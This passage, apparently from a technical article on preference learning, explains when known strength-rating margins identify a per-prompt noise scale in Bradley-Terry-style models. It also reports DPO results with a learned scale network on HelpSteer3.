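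The number of errors, which does not depend on scale, fell 35%, from 433 to 282. This is better evidence that the ratings helped, although it again comes from one run per method.

### When known margins determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues ask a related question about a model with fixed margin terms. Could such terms reveal a prompt's noise scale, which choices alone leave free? In their model, the preference probability is σ(t), with

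t = (Δ − m)/q

Here Δ is the reward difference between the preferred and the rejected response, m is a known number set from the strength rating, and q is the unknown scale for the prompt. The researchers prove that the exact values of t for a prompt's comparisons determine q and all the reward differences if and only if no assignment of numbers h to the responses satisfies m = h(preferred) − h(rejected) for every comparison.

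An example with three responses shows why. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 3, 1 and 0, and let q be 1. The reward differences are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. For each of two sets of margin terms, we can compute t from Δ = qt + m and test whether q = 2 would fit the same values of t.

| Margin terms (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Values of t | Reward differences if q = 2 | Do they add up? |
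|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 4 | Yes, 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 3, 1, 5 | No, 3 + 1 ≠ 5 |

With margin terms of 1, 1 and 2, rewards of 4, 1 and 0 and a scale of 2 fit exactly as well as the true values. These margin terms are the differences between h = 2, 1 and 0, so a change in the rewards can compensate for any change in q. With terms of 1, 1 and 1, no such numbers exist, and only q = 1 works. The reason is that reward differences cancel around the loop, which leaves

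t_AB + t_BC − t_AC = −(m_AB + m_BC − m_AC)/q

In the first case, the left side and the bracket on the right are both zero, so the equation does not constrain q. In the second case, the left side is −1 and the bracket is 1, so q must be 1.

The general proof uses the same idea. If two different scales q and q′ give the same values of t, the second set of reward differences must equal aΔ + (1 − a)m, where a = q′/q. Solving for m expresses every margin term as a difference between numbers attached to responses, which the condition rules out.

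In this model, strength ratings that add up perfectly carry no information about the noise scale. This is odd, because such ratings look like the best evidence that annotators are measuring something, and Thurstone made additivity the main check on such a scale. Ratings that fail to add up do determine the noise scale, even if the annotator gives every pair the same rating. But they may fail to add up only because the rating words are coarse. If the true gaps are 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 1, 1 and 1, and the calculated scale then depends on the rounding.

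The calculation is also more sensitive to errors in t when the discrepancy is small. With margin terms of 1, 1 and 1.9, the bracket is only 0.1, so an error in t affects the estimate of 1/q ten times as much as it would with terms of 1, 1 and 1.

A single pair per prompt never fixes the scale. If m = 1 and t = 0.5, for example, q = 1 with a reward difference of 1.5 and q = 2 with a difference of 2 both fit. More pairs help only if they close a loop or if the same pair appears with two different margin terms. Khorasani and colleagues found that none of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data met this condition, and 12 of 22,756 did in HelpSteer3. Even for those 12, a handful of labels gives only a crude estimate of t.

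An ordinal model with shared cut points can extract more from one pair, as the earlier example with 12% and 38% "much better" ratings shows. But it needs many ratings of that pair, because it uses how often each rating occurs. The known-margin model cannot use those frequencies because it does not describe how annotators choose a rating.

### One scale function for all prompts

Because separate scales are out of reach, Khorasani and colleagues fit one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt. They use it in DPO, where the language model's own probabilities supply the rewards. The procedure has four steps:

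1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot language models with fixed margin terms and q = 1, each on four of the groups.
2. For every pair, compute the margin from the pilot model that did not train on its prompt.
3. Compare these margins with the margin terms from the ratings, and fit the network for q to the differences.
4. Freeze that network and train the final language model with the resulting scales.

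The fitted q tends to rise where the pilot's margin is below the margin term and to fall where it is above. The researchers fix the geometric mean of q at 1, so the procedure estimates only relative scales. They also show that two prompts with identical pilot errors can have different fitted scales, so variation in q doesn't prove that noise varies.

The margin m can be subtracted after dividing the reward difference by the scale q, which treats the rating as a gap relative to noise, or before dividing, as in the theorem, which treats it as a gap in reward units. A third version subtracts first and also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. This normalization matters because, under certain conditions, prompts whose responses vary more in length get a larger q even if nothing else differs.

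The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HelpSteer3. The first column uses a Skywork reward model to compare answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The second uses GPT-4.1 to compare answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length.

| Training method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | – | 16.4% |
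| Fixed margin terms, q = 1 | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Learned q, divide first | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| Learned q, subtract first | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Length-normalised, q = 1 | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Length-normalised, learned q | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The learned scale added almost nine points with length normalisation but made little difference without it. In a direct comparison, the length-normalised version with the learned scale beat its q = 1 counterpart 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs, since each method had one run. The method also needs five extra pilot models.

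A scale can be useful even if it doesn't measure noise. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the network to predict how widely annotators' ratings of each pair varied. On held-out data, its predictions barely correlated with the actual variation (0.015). The resulting scales still helped a 1-billion-parameter model beat DPO on 56% of 400 prompts and 54% of another 800.

The researchers also tested whether strength ratings indicate reliability. They withheld one annotator's rating of a HelpSteer3 pair, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on the better response, and checked whether the withheld rating agreed too. It did in 96.4% of cases when the others' preferences were weak and in all 2,065 cases when they were strong. Nvidia's practice of keeping the three most similar ratings for a pair may have inflated both figures. The pattern supports using the ratings,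 but either larger utility gaps or less noise in strongly rated pairs could produce it.
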